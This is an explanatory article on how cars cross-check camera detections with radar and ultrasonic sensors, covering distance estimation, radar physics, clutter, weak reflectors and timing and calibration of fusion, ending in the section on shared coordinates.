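# Checking vehicle cameras against radar and ultrasonic sensors: how sensor fusion works and where it fails

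## How a car judges distance and why its cameras need a check

Many new cars can brake on their own, and some can also steer. To do either, a car must detect what is ahead and how far away it is. Most cars find objects mainly with cameras, which provide a detailed picture of the road but don't measure distance. Engineers therefore often add a depth sensor, which measures distance directly by timing a returned signal. Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors into one estimate of the car's surroundings. It includes cross-checking, which means using one sensor to confirm or reject what another detects.

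Cars usually measure the distance to objects on the road ahead with radar, which sends out radio waves and uses the echo to measure an object's distance, closing speed and direction. Darkness hardly affects radar, and bad weather affects it less than it affects a camera, according to *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026). Ultrasonic sensors in the bumper measure short distances, mostly for parking, by timing the echo of a sound pulse. Lidar measures distance with laser pulses and produces a dense set of points.

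### Driver assistance, driverless cars and emergency braking

How much a sensor error matters depends partly on who is driving. The standard scale of driving automation, from the engineering body SAE International, runs from level 0 to level 5. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout from a public-education campaign, places the main division between levels 2 and 3. Up to level 2, the human drives and must supervise constantly, even with feet off the pedals and hands off the wheel. A car that keeps its lane and its distance at the same time is at level 2. From level 3, the car drives while the feature is on, though at level 3 the person must take over on request. Driverless taxis are at level 4.

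The handout lists automatic emergency braking, which brakes by itself when a collision is imminent, at level 0 because it steps in only for a moment. However, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) notes that cars at any level may have crash-avoidance features, and that from level 3 up, avoiding crashes is part of the automated driving system's job.

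*Centralised and Decentralised Sensor Fusion-Based Emergency Brake Assist* (Deo, Palade and Huda, 2021) divides emergency brake assist into detection, which spots a critical situation and warns the driver, and action, which applies the brakes. The car uses distance to time both. A car closing at 15 metres per second on an obstacle 30 metres away will reach it in two seconds. If the car misjudges the distance as 36 metres, it calculates that it has 2.4 seconds, and it would cover six metres in the extra 0.4 seconds.

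### Four ways to get distance from one camera

A single image isn't enough to determine distance, because a small object nearby and a large one far away can produce the same pixels. Reddy and Liu (2026) point out in *Typography-Based Monocular Distance Estimation for Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems* that any distance in metres therefore depends on an extra assumption that supplies a real-world length. Camera methods differ mainly in where they get that length.

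One source is the size of a familiar object. van Dijk and de Croon (2019), in *How do neural networks see depth in single images?*, give the formula

$$Z = \frac{f}{h}H$$

where $Z$ is the distance, $f$ the focal length of the camera in pixels, $H$ the true size of the object and $h$ its size in the image. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a car 1.8 metres wide that spans 36 pixels is 50 metres away. The weak point is $H$. Reddy and Liu note that vehicle widths vary by tens of percent, and any error in the assumed width passes straight into the distance. People vary too: a child 1.1 metres tall, taken for an adult of 1.7, stands at about two thirds of the distance that the formula gives. Reddy and Liu's own remedy is to measure the characters on US licence plates, whose height regulations fix at between 63 and 72 millimetres depending on the state. That helps with cars, but pedestrians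 don't wear plates.

Even when $H$ is correct, errors in measuring pixels can still make the distance estimate wrong. The survey *Vision-based Vehicle Speed Estimation* (2021) gives the general rule that camera distance error grows with the square of the distance. In the example above, misjudging the width by one pixel changes the estimated distance by about 1.4 metres at 50 metres and by about 5.6 metres at 100 metres.

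The road surface offers another route. An object standing on flat ground touches it at some point, and the further away that point is, the closer it lies to the horizon in the picture. If $Y$ is the height of the camera above the road and $y$ the distance in the image from the horizon down to the contact point, then

$$Z = \frac{f}{y}Y$$

This works for any object, but only if the road is flat and the software knows the camera's exact height and tilt. An error in height scales every distance by the same factor, a limitation that *Gamma-from-Mono* (2025) reports for its own road-based method. Errors in tilt are worse. *Typography-Based Monocular Distance Estimation Framework for Vehicle Safety Systems* (2026) estimates that two degrees of pitch cause an error of more than 10% at typical following distances, and the error can be much larger with the road-plane formula. From a camera 1.3 metres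 up, the contact point of a car 30 metres ahead is only 2.5 degrees below the horizon. If braking tips the camera down by half a degree and the software does not correct for it, the car ahead appears to be nearly 38 metres away.

The change between frames is a third source of distance information. As a car approaches an obstacle, the obstacle's image grows, and its width divided by its rate of growth gives the time to collision without any assumption about size. To get a distance in metres, the software must also know how far the camera moved between the frames and assume that the object stood still, which other road users often don't. The growth is also small at first. At 50 metres and a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the 36-pixel car widens by about 0.7 pixels in a tenth of a second, less than the one-pixel error above. *Vision-based ACC with a single camera*, an early paper by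 Stein, Mano and Shashua, works out how the imaging geometry limits the accuracy of both distance and closing speed for a cruise control with one camera.

Most recent research leaves the choice of cue to a neural network, trained on images to output a distance for every pixel. The network's accuracy doesn't show which cues it has learned to use. Van Dijk and de Croon tested a network called MonoDepth by pasting cut-out cars into street scenes. When they moved a car up the picture, as if it were further away, but kept its size, the estimated distance rose roughly as it should. When they shrank the car and left its wheels in place, the estimate did not change. The network had learned something close to the road-plane method, and it was also sensitive to tilt. Its output reflected only about 70% of a simulated change in pitch. When the researchers pasted in a fridge and a dog, neither of which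 had appeared in the training images, the network interpreted them as flat road.

Newer networks are far better, though not reliable in every scene. In *What the Averages Hide*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested 11 of them on 4,406 images of everyday scenes. They counted an image as failed if fewer than half of its pixels had estimated distances within a factor of 1.25 of the true distance. The best network failed on 7.7% of images. In 78.8% of all failures, the network got the shape of the scene right and only the overall scale wrong. This is the same ambiguity as before, since a photograph of a blank wall looks much the same from one metre as from five.

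The 7.7% failure rate overstates how often these networks fail on driving scenes. Many of the hardest images show empty tables, and on KITTI, a standard set of road scenes, the network with the best overall rate failed on 0.3%. On DDAD, another driving set, at least one of the 11 networks failed on 62% of the images, but more than two seldom failed on the same image. These are general research models rather than the software that carmakers install, so the figures show what the method can do but don't measure any car on sale. They suggest that learned distance estimates are usually good on ordinary roads, with no guarantee for an unfamiliar vehicle or an odd scene.

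### False detections and missed detections

A camera system must detect an object before it can judge how far away it is, and it can make two kinds of detection error. A false detection is a report of an object that isn't there, which can make the car brake unnecessarily with traffic behind it. A missed detection is a failure to report an object that is there, so the car could hit someone.

A person on a poster is a common false detection. An object detector, the software that finds and labels things in an image, learns from many labelled pictures which outlines, colours and textures go with a pedestrian. A life-size photograph on the side of a bus has all of these features, but it is a flat object, meaning an image without the depth of the thing it shows. *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* (2018) reports that detectors often mistook depictions, reflections and clothes for real pedestrians, and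 did so with high confidence even when the figure was large in the image.

Training practice has not helped much. Annotators for *CityPersons* (2017), a widely used collection of labelled street images, were told to mark statues, mannequins, and people in posters or reflections as regions to ignore. Ignored regions normally don't affect a detector's score, so a detector that reports a poster as a person is not penalized. Some labels are also wrong. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of such collections, shows posters and reflections on car bodies that annotators had labelled as groups of distant people. *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* proposes teaching detectors to recognize depictions and reflections as separate classes. Adding a depth sensor seems even simpler, but researchers have made a production car with radar brake for a projected image of a pedestrian.

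A car may miss a pedestrian in a reflective jacket on a dark road. *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, reported that clothing meant to make people conspicuous to drivers may hide them from emergency braking systems. Automotive Dive reported that the IIHS tested a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester, all model year 2023, and that reflective strips hindered some of them but not all. The American motoring association AAA also got mixed results at night, from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection, according to the AASHTO Journal article *AAA: Pedestrian Safety Systems for Vehicles Improving*. Both organisations tested whole cars, so the camera may not be the only cause of the missed detections.

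Emergency braking for pedestrians is still useful. IIHS credits it with 27% fewer pedestrian crashes overall, though earlier IIHS research found no such benefit on unlit roads at night. In AAA's night-time tests, the share of collisions avoided rose from zero in 2019 to 60% in 2025.

### Redundant or complementary

A radar can check a camera because the two sensors rely on different physics. Low sun or darkness spoils a camera image but does not affect a radar echo, so the two should fail at different times. Suppose each reports a non-existent obstacle once in 1,000 situations. If the errors are independent, both will be wrong together once in a million situations. But if one in ten of the camera's errors has a cause that also makes the radar wrong, both will be wrong together about once in 10,000 situations, or about a hundred times as often. Checking against the radar would still catch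 nine in ten of the camera's false reports. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one condition makes both sensors fail together.

Much therefore depends on whether the sensors' errors are independent, which cannot simply be assumed. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021), a study of correlated errors in neural networks, found that independence cannot be assumed even when the networks are fed different data, but acknowledges that its findings do not carry over directly to sensors as different as camera and radar. Heavy rain or mud can impair more than one sensor, even if they work on different physical principles.

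Requiring the camera and radar to agree before the car brakes reduces false alarms but increases missed detections, because the car will not brake for an obstacle that either sensor misses. If each sensor independently misses one obstacle in 100, the car will fail to brake for about two in 100.

Much of the confusion about "redundant" sensors arises because the word has two meanings. Castanedo (2013), in *A Review of Data Fusion Techniques*, follows an older classification in which redundant sources report on the same target, so that their agreement adds confidence, while complementary sources supply different information about the scene. In safety engineering, sensors are redundant only if either could do the job alone. Camera and radar do not meet that stricter definition. Both can detect that something is ahead, but the camera has to infer the distance that radar measures, and radar is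 poor at telling what an object is and, as Reddy and Liu note, sometimes which lane it is in. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) uses the term "incomplete" redundancy, which fits this partial overlap, and advises judging a set of sensors by the failures it covers rather than by the number of sensors.

*Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020), by Mobileye, a supplier of camera-based driver assistance, argued that ordinary fusion is not truly redundant, because all the sensors feed a single model of the world and the car relies on all of them. It proposed two separate systems, one with cameras alone and one with radar and lidar, each able to drive the car. Mobileye was selling this alternative, but the criticism is fair, because a car that takes its distances from radar and its labels from the camera has no backup for either.

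### Radar and camera reach the brakes

The first production systems divided the work this way. In December 2008 Volvo Cars announced a system that would brake for pedestrians. A radar in the grille found objects and measured their distance, and a camera behind the mirror determined what they were. The car would brake by itself only if both sensors confirmed the object. Volvo's earlier systems had used half of the available braking power, and its safety expert Thomas Broberg said better sensors had made full power possible.

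The system went on sale in the S60 in 2010. By then Volvo Cars promised that it could avoid hitting a pedestrian at speeds up to 35 km/h, up from 20 km/h in the first announcement, and detect anyone at least 80 centimetres tall. Volvo also warned that the technology, much like the human eye, worked less well in the dark and in poor weather. Radar works in the dark, but the system needs both sensors to confirm a detection, so it works less well whenever the camera does.

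Suppliers saw false alarms as the main obstacle to safety-critical driver assistance. In *Sensor Fusion as an Enabling Technology for Safety-critical Driver Assistance Systems*, Altendorfer, Wirkert and Heinrichs-Bartscher (2010) wrote that such functions needed a false alarm rate close to zero, and proposed camera-radar fusion as the way to achieve it. Fusion improved the estimate of an object's sideways position and increased confidence that the object existed.

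The European Union then required emergency braking on all new types of heavy trucks and buses from 1 November 2013. The truck maker Scania had launched its camera-radar system that September. According to Andersson's *Model-Based Approach to Resource-Efficient Object Fusion for an Autonomous Braking System* (2015), it can prevent rear-end collisions with moving or stationary vehicles at up to 100 km/h. The system sounds a warning, then brakes fairly hard as a second warning, and applies the full brakes only if the driver still does nothing. This gives an attentive driver two chances to react before a mistaken detection causes an emergency stop.

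## What radar and ultrasonic sensors can and cannot confirm

Volvo Cars' first pedestrian system braked only if the radar confirmed what the camera had found. How useful that confirmation is depends on the object. Radar measures distance and closing speed very well but direction poorly. Its strongest echoes often come from metal structures that aren't in the car's path, while a person may produce one weak echo or none. Ultrasonic sensors work only within a few metres.

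### How radar measures distance and closing speed

Many car radars transmit continuously instead of sending separate pulses. Iovescu and Rao (2020), in *The fundamentals of millimeter wave radar sensors*, explain the method that the chipmaker Texas Instruments uses. The radar sends a signal whose frequency rises steadily, called a chirp. In their example the frequency rises from 77 to 81 GHz in 40 microseconds. The echo arrives after a short delay, and by then the radar is transmitting at a higher frequency. A circuit called a mixer outputs the difference between the two frequencies, which is proportional to the distance:

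$$\Delta f = S\,\frac{2d}{c}$$

Here $S$ is the rate at which the frequency rises, $d$ is the distance to the object and $c$ is the speed of light. The factor of two accounts for the wave travelling out and back. In the example, the frequency rises by 100 MHz every microsecond. The echo from a car 50 metres away takes a third of a microsecond to return, so the difference is about 33 MHz. If there are several objects, the mixer outputs several frequencies, and a Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, shows each as a separate peak.

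Two objects at nearly the same distance merge into a single peak. The smallest gap that the radar can separate, its range resolution, depends only on the bandwidth $B$, the span of frequencies that the chirp covers:

$$\Delta d = \frac{c}{2B}$$

A bandwidth of 1 GHz gives a range resolution of 0.15 metres, and the 4 GHz in the example gives 3.75 centimetres. Radar can measure the distance to a single object more precisely than this. *Understanding Range and Angular Resolution in mmWave Radar Devices* (Quintanilla, Block and Nafisi, 2025) gives a resolution of about 3 centimetres and an accuracy of about 1 millimetre for Texas Instruments' sensors. Unlike a single camera, radar can measure distance without assumptions about the object's size or the slope of the road.

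To measure closing speed, the radar sends a second chirp and compares the two echoes. The object has moved slightly in between, which shifts the phase of the echo, meaning the point that the wave has reached in its cycle. If $\lambda$ is the wavelength, $T$ the time between chirps and $\Delta\varphi$ the phase shift in radians, the closing speed is

$$v = \frac{\lambda\,\Delta\varphi}{4\pi T}$$

The radar's wavelength is only about 4 millimetres, so tiny movements produce large phase shifts. An object closing at 10 metres per second moves 0.4 millimetres in the 40 microseconds between chirps, which shifts the phase by about 74 degrees. A shift of more than half a turn is ambiguous, so with this chirp spacing the radar can measure closing speeds unambiguously only up to about 24 metres per second. Two cars approaching each other at 50 km/h each close at 28 metres per second, so a radar for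 ordinary roads needs shorter chirps or another way to resolve the ambiguity.

The phase shift measures only motion towards or away from the radar. Sideways motion has to be worked out from geometry, other sensors or a comparison of positions over time, according to *4D Radar Perception Algorithms for Autonomous Driving* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a review of radars that also measure height. A pedestrian crossing directly ahead therefore has almost the same closing speed as the road surface.

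### Why direction is less certain

A radar finds direction by comparing the echo at several antennas in a row. An echo from straight ahead reaches them all at the same moment, while an echo from one side reaches each antenna slightly later than its neighbour. *MIMO-SAR* (2021), a paper on sharper radar images for cars, gives the phase shift between neighbours as

$$\Delta\varphi = \frac{2\pi h\sin\theta}{\lambda}$$

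where $h$ is the spacing of the antennas and $\theta$ the angle of the object from straight ahead.

A radar with a wider antenna array can separate objects that are a smaller angle apart. *Performance Analysis of Automotive SAR With Radar Based Motion Estimation* (2022) gives the angular resolution, in radians, as the wavelength divided by the width of the array. At 77 GHz the wavelength is 3.9 millimetres, so an array 5 centimetres wide has a resolution of about 4.5 degrees. At 100 metres, that angle spans nearly 8 metres, or about two lanes. The same radar can separate objects whose distances from it differ by 15 centimetres.

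Designers can widen the array without fitting an antenna at every position because each pair of transmitting and receiving antennas acts as an extra element, or channel. *RadarOSV* (2026), which describes a research system that detects objects from radar alone, reports a resolution of about 14 degrees with 8 elements and about 1.3 degrees with 86, or 0.7 metres at a distance of 30 metres.

As with distance, radar measures the direction of a lone object more accurately than its resolution suggests. Quintanilla and colleagues give an error of around 1 degree straight ahead and up to 5 degrees at the edge of the field of view. But at 100 metres, an error of 1 degree is 1.7 metres, about half a lane. A vehicle in the next lane can therefore appear to be in the car's own lane, which Scholtes and Eckstein (2021) list among the known weaknesses of radar in *Systematic Categorization of Influencing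 Factors on Radar-Based Perception*.

Car radars often measure height less precisely than horizontal position. Most favour horizontal over vertical resolution because traffic moves in a plane, according to *Automotive Elevation Mapping with Interferometric Synthetic Aperture Radar* (2025). Without height information, the radar can't determine whether the car can pass under or over an object.

### Why a stopped car is hard to pick out

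Quintanilla and colleagues point out that radar's coarse angle measurements matter much less when objects differ in distance or speed. A car driving beside a guard rail stands out because its closing speed differs from the rail's, but that difference disappears when the car stops.

*RaMOD* (2026), a method for detecting moving objects with radar, sets out the reason. The closing speed of everything stationary comes entirely from the radar's own motion. For a car travelling straight ahead at speed $v_{\text{car}}$, it is

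$$v = v_{\text{car}}\cos\theta$$

and near the middle of the road $\cos\theta$ is almost exactly 1. Take a car doing 25 metres per second (90 km/h) towards a stopped vehicle 100 metres away, with a sign gantry 5 metres above the level of the radar at the same point on the road. The closing speeds of the vehicle and the gantry differ by 0.03 metres per second. Their distances differ by about 12 centimetres, less than a chirp of 1 GHz can separate. The only clear difference is an angle of just under three degrees, and it is vertical, where most radars are weakest. To such a radar, a gantry over an empty road looks much like a stopped vehicle.

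Returns from stationary objects also far outnumber the rest. *RadarScenes* (2021), a collection of radar recordings from 100 kilometres of town and country roads, contains 118.9 million returns. More than 90% of them, or over a million per kilometre, come from the stationary surroundings. Most of these are clutter, the engineers' term for returns from things that are not obstacles in the lane, such as the road, bridges, signs and barriers.

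Scholtes and Eckstein write that radar detects stationary objects well. Carmakers' software often discards these returns, especially if the object was not moving earlier, because the car would otherwise brake for overhead structures. If a vehicle slows to a halt in front of the radar, the software already has a track, which is a running estimate of the vehicle's position and speed, and can keep following it. A vehicle that was already standing when it came into view has no track, so the car may not brake for it.

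There was good reason to worry about false braking (braking for an obstacle that doesn't exist). Scholtes and Eckstein cite an analysis by comma.ai, a driver-assistance company, which searched its driving records for automatic braking where the human driver had not intervened. Overhead structures triggered two of the ten events it found, and a plastic container and a metal plate on the road triggered two more. Ten events are too few to give a rate, but they show that the problem occurred in ordinary driving.

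The Wingman Fusion system from the truck supplier Bendix only warns the driver if its camera cannot confirm that a stationary object ahead is a vehicle. Bendix still says in its 2021 guide that signs, bridges and other large metal objects may occasionally cause a false alert or brief false braking, and that this generation of technology is unlikely to eliminate such errors completely.

Discarding stationary returns can also remove some moving road users. *RaMOD* reports that its filter suppresses a small share of moving objects, mainly road users ahead travelling in the same direction as the car but much more slowly. The crossing pedestrian is at similar risk of being removed, though swinging arms and legs slightly widen the range of closing speeds in the echo.

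Scholtes and Eckstein describe one way to estimate an object's height without vertical rows of antennas. Part of the radar echo returns directly and part bounces off the road, and the two parts alternately strengthen and cancel each other as the car approaches. If the object is high above the road, the echo's strength fluctuates rapidly, which marks it as something the car can pass under. But the car has to cover some distance before the pattern appears, and a braking system has little distance to spare.

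### Pedestrians and other weak reflectors

A radar can confirm an object only if enough of the signal comes back. Metal reflects radio waves strongly, and a human body reflects them much less. The echo also weakens with the fourth power of the distance, since the wave spreads on the way out and again on the way back. Continental's *Surround Radar SRR600*, a specification for a radar that monitors the area around the car, gives a range of under 200 metres for cars and motorcycles and under 100 metres for pedestrians. By the fourth-power rule, an object detectable at only half the distance reflects about a sixteenth as much.

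Radar detects fewer objects than those ranges might suggest. *TransCAR* (Pang, Morris and Radha, 2023) reports that the radars missed 78.16% of pedestrians and 36.05% of cars in the training portion of nuScenes, a widely used set of driving recordings. The paper attributes this to the radars' low mounting position, their narrow vertical field of view, and wide beams that make small objects hard to detect.

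These rates probably overstate the problem for current cars. *RadarScenes* describes the radar data in nuScenes as very sparse because of the interface used to record them, and a braking system gets many chances to detect a pedestrian as the car approaches. But pedestrians are weak targets in other recordings too. In *CNN based Road User Detection using the 3D Radar Cube* (2020), based on about an hour of city driving, pedestrians produced an average of 2.04 returns, and 41.5% produced only one, which is enough to measure distance but gives almost no information about shape. Cyclists averaged 3.00 returns, with 18.8% producing only one, and cars averaged 3.30.

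Newer radars that measure height produce more detail. In *SD4R*, Bai, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested a detector that used only such a radar on recordings from the Dutch city of Delft. Within 25 metres ahead and 4 metres to either side, it scored 71.96 for cars, 52.32 for pedestrians and 86.10 for cyclists. The scores are average precision, a measure from 0 to 100 that penalizes both missed and false detections, so 52.32 does not mean that the radar found 52% of pedestrians. The test required boxes around cars to fit more exactly, so the scores for cars are hard to compare with the other two. Pedestrians and cyclists had the same requirement, and the detector scored much lower on pedestrians. The best method in the comparison that added a camera scored 60.91 for pedestrians.

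This limits what a missing echo can prove. Suppose a camera reports a pedestrian, 90% of such reports have been correct in the past, and the radar receives no echo. Suppose also that a false report never coincides with an echo, which makes a missing echo as informative as possible. With the nuScenes miss rate of 78%, the chance that the pedestrian is real falls only from 90% to 88%. For a car, with a miss rate of 36%, it falls to 76%. A system that did not brake because the echo was missing would usually be wrong in both cases. Wu and colleagues note more generally that the absence of a radar return does not imply free space.

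Some objects reflect even less than people. *CRAFT* (2022), another camera-radar detector tested on nuScenes, found very few returns from traffic cones and barriers, as well as from pedestrians and bicycles. It matched radar returns to 70% of the traffic cones the camera had proposed, but only 57% of those matches were valid. The rest were nearby clutter, so a return in roughly the right place can be a false confirmation.

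Foam and dry wood should also be hard for radar to detect, because they conduct electricity poorly and let much of the wave pass through. Carmakers rely on the same effect when they mount radars behind plastic bumpers. Radar can still detect weak reflectors, as it did with the plastic container in comma.ai's records. The strength of the reflection depends on an object's shape, size, moisture and angle as well as its material.

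How well radar detects a vehicle, even a large metal one, depends on the vehicle's shape and angle. A car reflects most strongly when the radar faces its front, back or side squarely. Scholtes and Eckstein also report that a radar may miss a flat trailer and detect the driver's cab in front of it instead, so the measured distance is too long by the length of the trailer. *RODNet* (2021), a radar-only detector, missed a car whose boot was open. It also missed distant cars when the echo from a nearer one masked theirs.

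### Ghost targets, interference and blocked sensors

Radar also produces false detections. A signal can bounce from a truck to a guard rail and return to the sensor from there. The radar calculates distance from the length of the whole path and direction from the last part of it, so it reports a second object beyond the rail, called a ghost target, where there is none. Guard rails, tunnel walls, concrete barriers and large signs often cause ghost targets. Scholtes and Eckstein note that because these structures are long, the false detection can persist over several measurements. A filter that rejects brief errors won't remove such a persistent detection.

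Discounting stationary objects doesn't always help either, because reflections can create apparent motion where nothing is moving, as *RadarScenes* notes. *Fast Rule-Based Clutter Detection in Automotive Radar Data* (2021) tested a set of rules for finding false returns that appear to move. The rules found almost 80% of them but also rejected 14% of the returns from real moving objects. Other correct returns from the same object usually remained, which makes the loss less serious for a car. But if a pedestrian produces only one return and the rules reject it, no return from that pedestrian remains.

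Reflections can also help radar detect road users hidden from the camera. Radar waves can bounce off the road, pass under the vehicle ahead, and return from a vehicle in front of it. Researchers have also detected pedestrians hidden between parked cars in this way. A radar return without a matching camera detection may therefore be a ghost target or a real, hidden road user, and one measurement may not be enough to tell which.

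Other cars' radars can interfere because they use the same frequencies. Scholtes and Eckstein cite earlier work which concluded that interference was unlikely to create false objects but could reduce sensitivity. The radar would then lose weak echoes first, including those from pedestrians. The review expected the problem to grow as more cars carried several radars and spent longer close together in towns. Continental lists interference mitigation among the SRR600's features.

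Dirt and weather affect the sensor more directly. Bendix warns that mud, snow or ice in front of the radar can cause false detections, and that a fully blocked radar triggers a fault. But Scholtes and Eckstein cite measurements in which a layer of ice had no effect, while water disturbed the beam. Wet snow and slush contain water, which may explain much of the difference. Heavy rain shortens the radar's range, whereas fog and dust have little or no effect. A knock can also turn the radar slightly, and a one-degree error shifts the measured position of an object 100 metres away by 1.7 metres to the side.

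### What imaging radars improve

Imaging radars, also called 4D radars, have many more channels than conventional radars and measure height as well as distance, direction and speed. They address the cause of the stopped-car problem because they can separate a vehicle from the bridge above it. Mobileye (2024) says that its imaging radar can handle this situation and that conventional radars struggle with it.

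Mobileye (2025) says the radar has over 1,500 channels, an angular resolution below 0.5 degrees and a range of up to 315 metres for pedestrians, motorcycles and cyclists. At 100 metres, half a degree spans 0.9 metres, compared with 8 metres for the 5-centimetre array above. That would be ample for the gantry example if it applied vertically, but Mobileye doesn't say whether it does. At the usual half-wavelength spacing, half a degree requires a row of about 230 elements, and 1,500 channels would fill only six or seven such rows. Reaching half a degree in both directions would require a different layout or more elaborate processing.

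The other large gain is in dynamic range, the ratio between the strongest and weakest echoes that a radar can process together. Mobileye claims 100 decibels, or ten billion to one, against 60 decibels, or a million to one, for other car radars. Its example is a child 150 metres from the car and a bus 10 metres away. The difference in distance alone makes the child's echo about 50,000 times weaker, and because the bus is also a far better reflector, the total ratio could easily exceed a million.

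These are a manufacturer's claims for a product due in cars from 2028, but other suppliers are moving the same way. In *Front radar premium*, Bosch promises direct height measurement and better classification of pedestrians, cyclists, tyres and pallets. Noam Arkind of the radar company Arbe told SAE Media, in *IAA 2025*, that radar is very sensitive but "noisy, it's low resolution, and it's hard to use". Arbe's answer is a radar with 2,304 channels. Vimal's *Hirain, Arbe land imaging radar contract for level 3 driving* (2026) reported that Arbe and Hirain had won a contract that year to supply imaging radar for an unnamed carmaker's level 3 cars. Elektronikpraxis' *Valeo liefert Radarsensorik mit 50-facher Auflösung an US-Elektroautohersteller* (2026) reported that Valeo would supply an American electric carmaker with radar of 50 times the resolution, intended to allow a later software upgrade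 to level 3.

A review by Wu and colleagues of research up to August 2026 found that even with more channels, 4D radars still give sparse and uneven returns, their height accuracy is limited, and reflections and clutter still produce false and missing returns. *RadarOSV* describes a system that could merge a car with a large vehicle right beside it, and that mistook a stationary roadside structure for a large vehicle. Imaging radar makes it safer to use stationary returns, but a radar that reports a roadside structure as a truck would still "confirm" a camera's mistake at the same spot.

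### Ultrasonic sensors

An ultrasonic sensor calculates distance by multiplying half the round-trip time of its sound pulse by the speed of sound, about 343 metres per second at 20 °C. An echo from an object 5 metres away takes 29 milliseconds to return. Sound travels more slowly in cold air, so a sensor that assumed 20 °C when the air was at −10 °C would overestimate the distance to an object 2 metres away by about 11 centimetres. Correcting for the air temperature removes most of that error.

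Ultrasonic sensors usually have a range of a few metres, because sound spreads out and air absorbs high frequencies quickly. A single sensor measures distance but not direction. If more than one sensor across the bumper receives an echo, software can compare the distances to estimate where the object is.

The echo an ultrasonic sensor receives depends heavily on the surface. Soft materials such as thick clothing absorb sound, and a thin pole reflects little of it. The wavelength is several millimetres, so a smooth surface acts like a mirror, and if it is slanted, the echo may miss the sensor. Strong wind can carry some of the sound away, and noise at the same frequency, such as the hiss of a truck's air brakes, can mask the echo. Snow and heavy rain also weaken the echo, according to *A C-Band Fully Polarimetric Automotive Synthetic Aperture Radar* (2021). These weaknesses are tolerable in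 a parking aid because the car is moving slowly and the driver can stop.

On the road, the short range rules the sensors out as a check on the camera. Take a range of 5 metres and hard braking at 7 metres per second squared. The braking distance is

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

At 18 mph, or 8 metres per second, the car would reach an obstacle 0.6 seconds after the first possible echo. Braking alone takes 4.6 metres, which leaves 0.4 metres, or about a twentieth of a second, for the sensor to receive the echo, the software to decide and the brakes to build up pressure. If those steps take 0.3 seconds, the car can stop in time only at speeds up to about 15 mph.

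A car travelling at 30 mph needs about 13 metres to brake to a stop. Even if it braked at full force from the moment an obstacle came within the 5-metre ultrasonic range, it would still hit the obstacle at about 23 mph. At 30 mph, a camera's detection of a pedestrian therefore needs to be confirmed long before the pedestrian is in ultrasonic range.

### What each sensor can confirm

Radar and ultrasonic sensors measure objects, but a driver also needs information conveyed by colour, markings and wording. A lane line has colour but practically no depth for these sensors to measure. The housing of a traffic light may return a radar echo, but the echo is the same on red and green. *All-Weather Object Recognition Using Radar and Infrared Sensing* (2020) found, using an experimental radar, that a metal stop sign reflects strongly compared with a pedestrian. The sign's wording does not affect the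 echo, however. The car has to get all this information from the camera, a map or another source.

| Object | Radar | Ultrasonic sensor, within a few metres | Left to the camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Distance and closing speed; software may discard the return if the car is stationary | Presence and distance | Brake lights, indicators and often the exact lane |
| Pedestrian | Distance and closing speed if there is an echo; a missing echo proves little | Presence and distance, though clothing can weaken the echo | That it is a person, and which way they face |
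| Cyclist | As for a pedestrian, usually with more returns | Presence and distance, though the frame is thin | Type of road user, hand signals |
| Sign | Presence and distance, especially if metal | Usually nothing, because the sign is too high or too far away | What the sign says |
| Lane line | Practically nothing | Nothing | Position, colour and type |
| Traffic light | At most the pole or housing | At most the pole | Whether it is red, amber or green |
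| Wall | Presence and distance, best if it faces the radar | Presence and distance, if it faces the sensor | Surface markings and openings |
| Overhead structure | Presence and distance; clearance only with good height measurement | Usually nothing, because it is above the beam | Clearance, if the radar does not measure height |

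## How camera and radar detections are matched and combined

A radar echo can confirm a camera detection only if both come from the same object. Matching radar echoes to camera detections is called association. The software has little information to use except position, speed and time, and an error in any of these can make it match the wrong pair.

Before matching detections, the software adjusts the measurements to the same time and converts them to the same coordinates. After matching, it updates each object's track and estimates whether the object exists. These steps must happen quickly. MathWorks' *Autonomous Emergency Braking with Sensor Fusion*, a worked example for engineers, simulates a child stepping out from behind other vehicles. The sensors first detect the child at 2.3 seconds, partial braking starts at 2.4 seconds, and the car stops about 2.1 metres short of the child.

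### Aligning the measurements in time

Cameras and radars measure at different moments and often at different rates. Dong, Zhuang and colleagues (2021), in *Radar Camera Fusion via Representation Learning in Autonomous Driving*, used test cars whose radar delivered 20 sets of measurements a second and whose camera delivered 10 images. For each image, their software took the nearest radar set and moved its objects to where they would have been when the camera took the image, assuming constant speed. This assumption introduces little error, because over 50 milliseconds even hard braking at 8 metres per second squared would put an object only a centimetre from its predicted position.

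An unnoticed delay causes a much larger error. If the software treats two measurements as simultaneous when they are 50 milliseconds apart, it misplaces an object closing at 30 metres per second by 1.5 metres. If the car is turning at 20 degrees per second, it rotates by one degree in that time. For an object 47 metres away, this shifts its estimated position sideways by 0.8 metres.

Fan, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Robust sensor fusion against on-vehicle sensor staleness*, found such delays in driverless cars from their company, Zoox. They tested a detector that combines lidar, radar and cameras. With synchronized data, it found 74.5% of cars and 37.6% of pedestrians. When the camera images were 100 milliseconds late, it found 45.6% of cars and 5.7% of pedestrians. It did better with no camera data (69.6% and 37.5%), but it still had lidar, which most cars with camera and radar don't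 have. Including a small share of mistimed data in training raised the results with late images to 73.7% and 34.4%, so a delay of this size is manageable if the designers train the network for it.

### Converting to shared coordinates

A radar reports distance and angle from its own position, while a camera reports pixels. To compare them, the software needs to know exactly where each sensor sits and which way it points, which engineers establish by calibration. It can then project a radar return at the point $(x, y, z)$ into the image:

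$$s\,\mathbf{p}=K\,(R\,\mathbf{q}+\mathbf{t})$$

Here $\mathbf{q}=(x,y,z)$ is the return's position relative to the radar, $R$ and $\mathbf{t}$ are the rotation and shift between the two sensors, and $K$ contains the camera's focal length and image centre. The result $\mathbf{p}=(u,v,1)$ contains the pixel coordinates $u$ and $v$, and $s$ is a scale factor. With most car radars, the software has to assume the height $z$.

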